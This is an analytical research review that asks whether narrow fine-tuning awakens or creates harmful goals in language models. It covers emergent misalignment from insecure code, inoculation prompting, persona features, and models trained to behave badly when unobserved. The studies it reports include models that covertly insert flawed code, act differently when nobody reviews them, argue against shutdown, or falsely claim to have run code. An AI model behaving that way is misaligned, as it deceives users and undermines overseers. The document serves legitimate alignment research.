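A prompt can make the same selection. One example is the 44-character instruction "Promote Corvane's products whenever you can." *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which sets out rules for counting the bits in a written description, uses one bit per character for English, which gives 44 bits. It also offers an alternative of ten bits per word, based on a restricted vocabulary of 875 words. Five of the six words would then take 50 bits. If the brand name takes another 20, enough to pick one name from a million, the total is 70.

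This instruction is a very short program in the sense that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used for task complexity, and a capable assistant would probably follow it. Doing so would show only that the assistant understood the instruction, as with "You are a Corvane salesperson".

So the fifty dialogues could have specified the goal, or at least which firm it concerned, without a goal already in the model. In the Bayesian example, each recommendation multiplied the odds of a salesperson by five, providing log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of evidence. Fifty independent recommendations provide about 116 bits, and 20 bits are enough to overcome odds of a million to one against. If the dialogues were so alike that only a fifth of this evidence was new, they would still provide about 23 bits.

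| What the bits are for | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Selecting one character from a million equally likely ones | 20 |
| The six-word instruction to promote Corvane | 44 to 70 |
| Evidence in fifty independent recommendations that the speaker is a salesperson | 116 |
| The full text of the fifty dialogues, at four characters per token and one bit per character | 40,000 |
| A bare French–English word list with 10,000 entries of 15 characters, at one bit per character | 150,000 |

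A result like Donoway and colleagues' is impressive for an ability because nobody could write out how to do mathematics in such a small change to the weights. But a change that small can hold the goal of selling kettles. At the two to three bits per trained number that Tan and colleagues measured, a hundred trained numbers could store the instruction several times over.

The small amount of fine-tuning needed to give the model this goal shows that, before fine-tuning, the model could already represent the goal and portray someone who had it. But almost any other goal that can be stated in a sentence would have needed about as little fine-tuning, so this is no reason to think that the model already had this one.

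A model can also need a lot of adaptation for reasons unrelated to understanding. Post-training teaches assistants to refuse some requests, so a one-line instruction to help poison a water supply should fail even if the model understands it perfectly. The amount of adaptation needed then reflects how strongly the model was trained to refuse, as well as the length of the description.

### How abilities differ from motives

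The rule that excluded the dictionary from the translation test is easy to apply because a prompt that supplies an ability usually has to be long. The dictionary in the table takes 150,000 bits, while the request to imitate a translator takes a few dozen. Prompts that reveal a goal and prompts that supply one don't differ in length this way. "Remember who pays for this service" and "Promote Corvane's products" are about the same length, so an auditor has to judge them by their meaning. Similarly, fifty training dialogues are too few to teach a model French but more than enough to indicate a favourite brand.

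Some goals take more information to specify. Suppose Corvane's board has secretly marked 400 of its 4,000 products for special promotion, and the list follows no pattern. Specifying the list would take nearly 1,900 bits. If each dialogue mentioned one product, the dialogues could reveal at most fifty of the 400. A model that went on to promote exactly the right 400 must have got most of the list from somewhere else. This would rule out the dialogues as the source of the whole goal, but it would not prove that the model had wanted to promote those products, since it might have read the list in pre-training.

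Abilities and goals also differ in how much behaviour it takes to demonstrate them. If a model writes one correct program that is too long to get right by luck, it has some ability to program, however often it fails. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition reflects this by requiring only that *some* reasonable prompt should work, so searching through thousands of prompts for one that does is a fair way to look for an ability. But a single recommendation of a Corvane kettle is almost no evidence of what a model is trying to do. A goal requires steering across varied circumstances, so the evidence for one depends on how often the model steers and in how wide a range of situations. Someone who searches a million prompts and reports the one that produced a sales pitch has shown only that the model can produce one, and the longer the search took, the less typical that output is.

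Goals are also easier to fake than abilities. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting anyone dead, but to write out a grandmaster's winning combination, they must be able to find it themselves or copy it from a book. Similarly, a model that solves a hard equation in the role of a mathematician has still solved it, while a model that expresses devotion to Corvane in the role of a salesperson may have no devotion outside the role, or none at all.

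Even with abilities, it can be unclear which one a success demonstrates. *Generalization or Memorization?* attributes strong scores on chess benchmarks to pattern-matching that doesn't generalise to a deeper understanding of the game. KinGPT can solve beginner puzzles, but this doesn't show that it can play well from an unfamiliar position. Goals are harder to infer than abilities, because behaviour that fits one goal usually fits several others.

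The bit counts bear only on whether the Corvane model had its goal before the training, so they don't show that the goal is a pretence afterwards. If the model now steers towards Corvane's sales whenever it has an opportunity, it has the goal in the minimal sense, and a model that always acts as if it has a goal is hard to distinguish from one that has adopted it.

### When behaviour goes beyond the data

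Defenders of the dormant reading can accept all the bit counts and still point out that none of the dialogues contained a checklist, a story or any code. They can argue that whatever the trained model does in those settings beyond what the dialogues specified must have come from the model.

This reasoning is sound for abilities. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so when a password-locked model recovers most of its skill after seeing one, the skill was already in the model. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the work of a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B, so the extra accuracy couldn't have come from the demonstrations. In emergent misalignment, the behavior that goes beyond the fine-tuning data is much more alarming.

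For Corvane, the surplus can be stated exactly. Compare two hypotheses about what the dialogues teach. On the narrow one, the assistant recommends Corvane when someone asks about kitchen appliances. On the broad one, it promotes Corvane everywhere. Both predict the same reply in every dialogue, so the evidence each dialogue provides between them is:

log₂ [P(reply | broad) / P(reply | narrow)] = log₂ 1 = 0 bits

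The fifty dialogues identified the firm but gave no information about the breadth, and five million dialogues of the same kind would not have given any either. Something about the model, or about how training changes it, must have determined the breadth.

It doesn't follow that that something was a motive. The salesperson who joined Corvane on Monday may think of a window display by Wednesday that nobody at the firm had suggested. The idea goes far beyond any instructions and comes from the salesperson's years of learning what sells, but the firm supplied the aim. The planted agent from the earlier example might produce the same display, so we can't tell from the display which of them is in the shop.

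Researchers could find out how much of the surplus such knowledge explains by giving the model, before fine-tuning, the six-word instruction and the same three tasks. If it writes a checklist with storage boxes, a story with a Corvane torch and code with a biased tie-break, it already knew what a determined promoter would do in each case, and the dialogues only had to indicate that it should behave like one. If the instruction never produces the tie-break but the fine-tuned model keeps writing it, knowledge of the role explains less. Even then, fine-tuning might make a model keep to a role more consistently than a prompt does, so researchers would want to try several prompts before looking for a motive.

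This comparison doesn't explain why the change is broad, because a model could know what a promoter would do in a story without treating the dialogues as a promoter's work. One possible explanation is that the persona selection model is right, and the network treats the fifty recommendations as evidence about the recommender's character. Another is that training can make a broad change more easily than a narrow one. The password experiments offer some support for this, since training on one subject tended to unlock the others even when the passwords differed. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general idea of a correct answer may be more salient to a model than the idea of a correct answer in biology. Similarly, promoting a firm might be a more natural pattern for a network than promoting it only in kitchens.

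Both explanations attribute the breadth to a real tendency in the model, but one that is unrelated to Corvane and would make loyalty to the rival firm spread just as widely. A dormant Corvane goal would make loyalty to Corvane spread more widely. The relevant evidence is therefore the surplus that remains after subtracting what equivalent training would produce for a comparable firm. If nothing remains, the breadth of the new behaviour is no evidence of a dormant goal.

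If something does remain, the cause could still be that the model has learned more about Corvane than about the rival. Ruling this out would require two firms that the model has learned about equally well and that are equally prominent in the dialogues.

### Comparing tendencies between equally able models

Kane and colleagues come closest to a comparison of this kind. They made pairs of models that should have similar abilities but differ in a hidden tendency. In each pair, one model behaved badly, for example by ignoring a danger in the user's plans, whenever the prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. The other was trained on the same prompts but always with good replies. The five tendencies were flattery of bad reasoning, omission of risks, laziness, impulsive advice and arguing against an AI system's shutdown.

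Ordinary testing could not tell the two apart. The researchers tried ten ways of coaxing out the hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's reply or casting it as a different character, and both models misbehaved at indistinguishable rates. They then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, with no mention of whether anyone was watching, while letting the training change only a random fraction *p* of the parameters. They compared the result with unrestricted training:

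recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction *p* / score after training all parameters

When only 5 per cent of the parameters could be trained, the model with the hidden tendency showed the behaviour more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. In a second experiment, each of the five models was trained on all five kinds of bad behaviour. Four recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour and much less of the others. The fifth, the lazy model, had trouble learning even laziness under this restriction.

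Short training can therefore reveal more than an ability. Both models in a pair can write a reply that omits a risk, and full training makes both do so, but one needs fewer changes because it already omits risks under some condition. The evidence for a dormant goal is this difference between matched models. It is easy to miss, because training too few parameters taught neither model anything and training too many taught both the behaviour. If whoever trained the Corvane model updated the whole adapter, the training might have been equally fast with or without a dormant goal.

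The method was also tested on a tendency that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier team needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this, and the same search found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the adapter's parameters trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

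Developers probably train their models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, and that training could explain the zeros in that contrast even if the model had no special tendency to invent results. A comparison on Gemma3-27b-it is less open to this objection. Gemma tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly with 5 per cent of the parameters. It needed at least 25 per cent to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence, habits that developers have no obvious reason to train against. But both habits are far from how an assistant normally writes, and they may have been harder to learn for that reason alone.

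Faster learning also doesn't identify the hidden tendency precisely. Kane and colleagues tested seven models that other researchers had built with hidden behaviours, and deliberately used training examples that were only related to each behaviour. For example, a model trained to be sceptical of certain AI legislation learned more quickly than an ordinary model to dismiss safety checks and urge the rapid release of AI systems. This is useful to an auditor who doesn't know exactly what to look for, but it also means that a model that learned quickly to sell Corvane's products might have a hidden tendency to favour household brands in general, or whatever a sponsor seems to want. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms.

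Their experiments detect a tendency to produce a certain kind of reply, and most of the tendencies they studied are habits that don't require a goal. A model can omit risks without trying to get anyone hurt. Arguing against shutdown comes closest to a goal, but they scored what the model wrote about shutting down AI systems and did not test whether it would act to prevent a shutdown if given the chance. For Corvane, a positive result would likewise show that the model was already inclined to recommend the firm under some condition. To count as a goal, that inclination would also have to lead the model to find new ways of making the sale when the familiar ones were unavailable.

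## Does narrow harmful training awaken a goal or create one?

In emergent misalignment, as in the invented Corvane case, a model's behaviour changes far more broadly than its fine-tuning data require. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. For instance, some of the code would let an attacker inject commands into a database, and some would give too many people access to a file. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, note that nothing in the examples mentions the flaws.

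The fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the original rate of such answers at 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The later GPT-4.1 reached about 50 per cent, and an open model specialised in code stayed below 5 per cent. Even a badly affected model therefore answers many questions normally.

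Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. In a more informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both versions taught much the same code, so it is unlikely that learning to write bad code simply damages a model's other behaviour. The versions differed in what they implied about the assistant, which is being helpful when it gives a teacher flawed code on request but careless or malicious when it slips the same code into a stranger's program.

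However, the control doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the malice. A model that already had a dormant aim of doing harm might respond to the covert examples but not to the classroom ones.

### Inoculation prompting

If the breadth of the change depends on what the examples imply about the assistant, giving the bad behaviour another explanation should make the change narrower. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a short instruction before each training example and leaving it out after training. They first trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering new questions in English.

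Researchers fine-tuned models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained cheating on tasks, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment for all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction.

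Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction explains away the malice that the examples would otherwise imply. The earlier Bayesian sum shows how this could work. An ordinary assistant that obeys an instruction to be evil would write the same insecure reply as one that is malicious by default, so the evidence is:

log₂ [P(reply | instruction, malicious by default) / P(reply | instruction, ordinary but obedient)] ≈ log₂ 1 = 0 bits

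The instruction's meaning matters, as it should if this explanation is right. An instruction that described an assistant whose code often has subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model that a character called Alice always writes in capitals. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

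Real models follow such instructions less reliably than the sum assumes. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the instructions often failed to make the original model misbehave, perhaps because it refused harmful requests. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to prevent it better afterwards. That fits the sum, since an instruction the model only partly follows would explain away only part of the evidence.

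Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" can still bring out broad misalignment, although that instruction never appeared in training and is only about code. Tan and colleagues call this mysterious. The tendency looks dormant because ordinary prompts don't reveal it and this narrow one does. But it most likely came from the insecure-code training itself, so finding it afterwards isn't evidence that the original model had it.

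### The toxic persona feature

Researchers have also looked inside the models for what spreads the bad behaviour from one subject to others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) examines GPT-4o's internal activity, which the team could access because they worked at OpenAI. They produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

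To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers the model computes. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data, which gave 2.1 million features. They then picked the thousand features whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning and tested each by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activity while the model writes.

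The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary pre-training text. It also responds when users try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. This "toxic persona" feature is a cause of misalignment as well as a sign of it, since steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

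The feature also appears to represent a kind of character. When Wang and colleagues strengthened it, the model answered in the style of a comically evil villain. If training had selected a ready-made character, we would expect extra traits like this theatricality, just as a Corvane salesperson might come with patter and exaggeration.

Reinforcement learning gave the same result with much less information per example. The researchers rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any, and it became broadly misaligned. It sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because training can draw on something the model already represents. This shows that selecting the character took little information, as with the 20 bits that picked out a Corvane salesperson, but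 it doesn't show that the character already controlled the model's behavior.

The model could also come to resemble different characters, depending partly on the training data, and a single dormant aim would not explain that variation. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm and satire. Blatantly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction and led to more absurd answers, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Similarly, replacing Corvane's name in the dialogues would change which firm the model promoted.

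### Safety training as a possible mask

Perhaps base models are malicious by nature, safety training hides this, and harmful fine-tuning exposes it. Emergent misalignment would then reveal a malicious goal that was already dormant in every assistant.

Wang and colleagues could test this because OpenAI keeps versions of its models that it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. If safety training were hiding broad misalignment, these "helpful-only" models should already show it. The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7 per cent on the misalignment test, but this came from a few narrow faults rather than broad misalignment. The worst was that it sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. This shows that harmful fine-tuning does more than remove refusals, but it doesn't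 rule out misalignment in the base model, because helpfulness training could also hide it.

The suicide suggestions are an exception. Nobody had known about them, but the tendency seems to have been active already, and fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made the suggestions more frequent.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) favours a version of the unmasking view, on which narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training and returns it towards its earlier state. Drake and Eberstadt tested this in Qwen2.5-32B by measuring how far the model's internal activity moved back towards the base model and how far it moved towards a "persona direction", the average difference between the model's activity on misaligned and on aligned answers. All the fine-tuned assistants moved back towards the base model by about the same amount, including those trained on secure code. Only the ones that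 became misaligned also moved towards the persona direction. Since erosion also occurs in models that don't become misaligned, it can't explain the misalignment.

The change is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent, though the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. If the quick recovery showed that the good aims had been dormant, the quick corruption would show that the bad aims had been dormant too, and the triviality objection would apply again.

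### A structure that predates the harmful training

Wang and colleagues identified the toxic persona by comparing models before and after harmful training. Someone could object that they found a trace of what the training changed and then noticed that it resembled a villain. Nadaf, an independent researcher, avoided this objection by extracting a candidate persona from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, and settling on it before any harmful fine-tuning.

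The extraction begins with a reply that the model writes under a neutral instruction. The model then processes that reply twice more, once after an instruction that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that presents the speaker as careful. The reply is identical both times, so any difference in the model's activity must come from how the instruction describes the speaker. At each point the activity is a list of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf averaged the differences over each reply, collected these averages for many replies on one subject, and kept the four directions that captured most of the variation. Together these directions define a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120 dimensions.

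Nadaf did this separately for four subjects, including code and sports. The four subspaces shared about 51 per cent of their content on average, compared with the 0.08 per cent expected for random subspaces. Most of this shared content also lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style. The model seems to represent a speaker's recklessness in much the same way whether the subject is code or sports.

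To remove the subspace from the model's activity *h*, or to add a direction *v* from it, one computes:

removed: *h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

added: *h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *U* is a table whose columns are the subspace's directions, and *α* is the dose. If *h* had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the subspace were the first axis, removing the subspace from *h* would leave (0, 4).

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same step with random directions |
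|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning with nothing removed | 27.7% | – |
| Subspace removed throughout the fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the untouched model, at increasing doses | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Subspace removed after the fine-tuning, while the model answers | About 36% fewer | Almost no change |

At least 98 per cent of the steered model's answers remained coherent at all these doses, so garbled text doesn't explain the 45.4 per cent. At the highest dose, the model that had never received harmful training behaved worse than the one that had.

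This is the best evidence so far that a structure involved in emergent misalignment existed before the training that produced the misalignment. Nadaf extracted the structure by taking the difference between the model's activity when told that a speaker is reckless and its activity when told the opposite. Adding that difference therefore works like a prompt that says "you are dangerously reckless", but acts directly on the network's internal activity. Like the prompt "You are a Corvane salesperson", it supplies the character whose aims are in question. Without this addition, the untouched model gave no misaligned answers.

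The last row of the table is also evidence against a simple awakening. If fine-tuning had only switched on the reckless character, removing the character's subspace should have removed nearly all of the misalignment, but about two thirds remained. Nadaf can't tell whether the training had built other routes to the same behaviour or whether removal at that stage is just less effective. Editing the trained weights didn't work either. In the most informative attempt, about 97 per cent of the deleted structure formed again within the space Nadaf had cleared.

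The clean result in the second row has a serious limitation. Removing the subspace during training also prevented the narrow behaviour, bad advice on the subject of the training data, so the model may have had no misalignment to spread. The model could still learn from harmless data with the subspace removed, but this doesn't show whether the operation took away a specifically harmful structure or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

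Nadaf tested only one model, and the original experiment replicated poorly on it. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step of training on the same code in a classroom framing. But after 375 steps, the insecure-code versions gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and the classroom versions gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found.

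The origin of the structure is also uncertain, because Nadaf extracted it from a finished assistant. Pre-training may have produced it, or post-training may have sharpened it while teaching the model what to avoid. Drake and Eberstadt provide a partial answer from the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Their own persona direction could already distinguish misaligned from aligned text in the base model, but adding it to that model mostly produced incoherent text rather than coherent misbehaviour. The base model could represent the difference but not reliably act on it, which falls well short of a working aim.

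### One villain or several

If fine-tuning on harmful data switched on a single evil character, different datasets should all lead to that character, and some do. Nadaf compared three models trained respectively on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and found that training had shifted their activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical.

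But those three datasets all consist of people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In one model, the medical-advice direction had a similarity of 0.77 with the financial-advice direction and −0.04 with the insecure-code direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model that had learned bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. Rewriting advice datasets as code, or code datasets as advice, without changing their content reduced misalignment by about half on average. Much of the apparent unity may therefore come from the shared format.

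The same work shows that the misbehaviour is less general than the word "broad" suggests. For each of 822 test prompts, Li and colleagues compared the original model's activity on the prompt with its activity on the future training data. The closer the two were, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Distance made no such difference when they instead prompted a model to act as an evil character. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona. Their result rules out a wholesale switch, but the model could still be adopting a character more readily in situations that resemble its training data.

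Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to portray characters. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of each of 100 people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time. That rose to 48 per cent after training on secure code and to 73 per cent after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when repeating a question in the same role, although training on secure code caused much of that loss too.

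A model that had simply become a villain should answer such a questionnaire as a villain would. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play a toxic character, their ratings for care and fairness dropped. Those ratings stayed high in the models trained on insecure code, which answered without an assigned role. In one large model, Qwen3-235B, the activity for different characters also varied along fewer directions after the harmful training, most clearly in the last layers. These results don't rule out a shift towards darker characters, since a model could shift and deteriorate at once. But deterioration is a change that training made, rather than the awakening of something already there.

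The resulting character can even be inconsistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better. The models trained on medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. The models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice also gave harmful answers, but they chose the aligned description every time. When shown one of its own answers next to an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 97 per cent of the time if the answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time if it was harmful.

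A model can behave harmfully and describe itself as aligned without concealing anything, so this pattern doesn't establish that it has a hidden harmful aim, although a model with such an aim would also describe itself as aligned. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were nearly unrelated, so training could change one and mostly leave the other alone. Whether or not the model was concealing an aim, the training data determined which pattern appeared.

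### Training that bypasses the character

The fine-tuning method can affect whether training draws on the bad character at all. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure code, using either low-rank adapters or full fine-tuning. With a rank-one adapter, 10.4 per cent of answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 1.3 per cent at rank 64 and to about 0.3 per cent with full fine-tuning, although the fully fine-tuned model did learn to write insecure code. The rank-one adapter moved the model's activity towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved it away, so the shift came from the method rather than the harmful content.

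Their explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so training instead draws on the reckless character, who would write such code anyway. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the mechanism and doesn't need the character. If so, training uses the character when nothing better is available. If the harmful examples were awakening an existing aim, the effect should not depend so heavily on how many parameters were trained.

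The pattern isn't universal. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of the same model's answers misaligned, and full fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to misalign GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad advice is closer to general misbehaviour than insecure code is, and that the distance varies between models, but they could not measure it in GPT-4o. When they steered a smaller model away from the persona direction during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. The training apparently compensated for being pushed in the opposite direction, whereas Nadaf had removed the directions altogether.

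Another way to look for a dormant aim is to expose the model to material that most strongly activates its bad character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified features in four open models that cause misalignment when strengthened. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent from harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many of these were about villains, domination and coercive control.

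Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce the effect, even after the researchers turned them into replies to suitable questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. But when another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, training on those pairs raised the rate to 10.4 per cent, with far less incoherence. Training the same model on similar pairs based on random documents produced a rate of only 4 per cent, so the villainous content did contribute.

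Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. Text about a villain would strengthen the representation of villains without implying that the assistant is one. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the human-written replies also made the models' answers less coherent, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the synthetic answers' format and phrasing.

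### A bad character and a bad aim

If the model before fine-tuning only represents a bad character, it should misbehave when a prompt or a change to its internal activations evokes that character. If it has a dormant goal of doing harm, it should also misbehave under some neutral condition that does neither.

| Result | Answer it favours | Why it isn't decisive |
|---|---|---|
| A classroom framing or an inoculation prompt greatly reduces the breadth | Represented but not pursued | A dormant aim might also respond only to covert harm |
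| Models without safety training behave well until the harmful training | Absent, as against hidden by safety training | Training for helpfulness could hide an aim too |
| A toxic persona feature is active on pre-training text and steers behaviour | Represented but not pursued | Steering shows what the feature can cause, not what the model was pursuing |
| A subspace from the untouched model can prevent or produce misalignment | Represented but not pursued | Its removal also abolished the narrow behaviour |
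| Full fine-tuning on insecure code bypasses the persona in one model | Absent but readily acquired | The same method misaligns GPT-4o |
| Portrayal of characters deteriorates, and self-descriptions conflict with behaviour | Absent but readily acquired, without one intact character | A shift of character may happen at the same time |
| Villainous documents written by people fail where synthetic answers succeed | Represented, and then attached to the assistant | The documents also made the models incoherent |

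None of these experiments found a neutral condition that made a model broadly harmful when it had not been fine-tuned. They were not designed to search for one, so a dormant aim remains possible. But the results give no positive reason to believe in it, because we would expect the same evidence, including the speed and breadth of the change, if the model only represented the aim or could readily acquire it. A model's knowledge of how bad characters behave is enough to explain the harmful behaviour that goes beyond the training data.

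It is also doubtful that the training produces a goal. The misaligned models recommend crimes, praise tyrants and give dangerous medical advice, but these behaviors don't obviously serve any one outcome, and Wang and colleagues found that the mixture varied with the dataset. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often harmed the user. This looks more like a trait such as malice or recklessness than like the Corvane model's steady pursuit of sales.

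## What does the quick return of a suppressed behaviour show?

Researchers who study emergent misalignment don't know whether the original models ever had a goal of doing harm. In other experiments, researchers control what the network learns. They teach it a behaviour, train it to stop showing that behaviour, and then measure how quickly the behaviour returns. A quick return suggests that the network kept some of what it had learned. The strength of this evidence depends on how long a network that had never learned the behaviour would take to learn it.

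### Savings

The idea comes from the psychology of memory. In *Über das Gedächtnis* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, let time pass, and learned the same lists again. Relearning usually took him less time, even when he could no longer recite a list. Psychologists call the proportion of time he saved "savings":

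savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If a list took 20 minutes to learn at first and 15 minutes to relearn a month later, the savings are 25 per cent. The natural explanation is that some of the first learning survived, though not enough to recall the list.

But months of memorising may also make a person better at memorising anything. If a new list also took only 15 minutes by then, the quick relearning would be a result of practice, not of memory for the old list. A fair test therefore compares relearning the old list with learning an unseen one at the same stage.

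Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that early neural networks showed savings too. Networks also allow a cleaner comparison than people do, because researchers can train a second network in the same way but leave out only the material being tested.

### Suppression and removal

A behaviour can disappear because the network has lost whatever produced it, or because something now blocks it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by studying networks whose abilities they knew exactly. With a tool that converts a short program directly into a network's weights, they built a network that counts how often one letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter.

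Jain and colleagues designed some of the fine-tuning strings so that the new letter always outnumbered the old one by a fixed amount. If every string had three more *b*s than *a*s, for example, the network could keep counting *a*s and add three. It would then answer "five" for a string with two *a*s and nine *b*s. They found that fine-tuning typically adds a small adjustment of this sort, which they call a wrapper, and leaves the old ability intact.

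Removing a few weights or neurons made a network do its original task again. This is good evidence of suppression, because deleting parts of a network is very unlikely to create an ability to count. Jain and colleagues also trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar and on simple children's stories, so that the abilities were learned rather than built in. After fine-tuning had hidden an ability, they trained the network again on some of its original data, and the ability returned within a few gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights). On its own, this quick return is weaker evidence of suppression, because the original data also teach the ability.

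When a network stops showing a behaviour, the behaviour may be suppressed or almost removed. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 numbers into four and reconstruct them. Each number stood for a feature that might be present in the input. They then trained the networks to stop outputting one feature, B.

In some networks, the researchers froze the half that squeezes the input into four numbers, so only the output half could change. B's output fell almost to zero, but resetting one constant added to that output restored much of the network's ability to detect B, raising its score from 0.505 to 0.815 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the squeezing half could change as fast as the output half, the score after the same reset was only 0.501. In those networks, B had largely faded from the four numbers, although more flexible tests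 still found traces of it.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a repair that made B's output large without making it accurate. The output was larger on inputs that contained only an opposing feature, A, than on inputs that contained only B, and its score on mixed inputs was 0.159, far worse than guessing. A successful repair therefore has to restore the output in the right cases and only those.

### Why raw speed shows little

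In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small language model to complete a sentence with a secret number. They then edited the model in different places to stop it from giving the number, and retrained it on the secret. They counted the training steps until it gave the number with a probability above 90 per cent.

| Where they edited the model | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|
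| Nowhere | 2 |
| Attention values | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Both of these | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. But the unedited model, which already knew the secret, has a recovery time of two steps, so the test can't distinguish a model that kept everything from one that lost a great deal. The test also didn't include a model that had never seen the secret. If a network can learn one short string for the first time in only two or three steps, as it might, these results show no savings from earlier learning.

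A variant of the test did include such a comparison, but on the measure it used, the edited model behaved like one that had never known the secret. Rupa and Andy trained the models on ordinary background text that never mentioned the secret. Over fifty steps, the edited model never gave the secret a probability above 0.0026, and a network that started from random weights stayed below 0.016.

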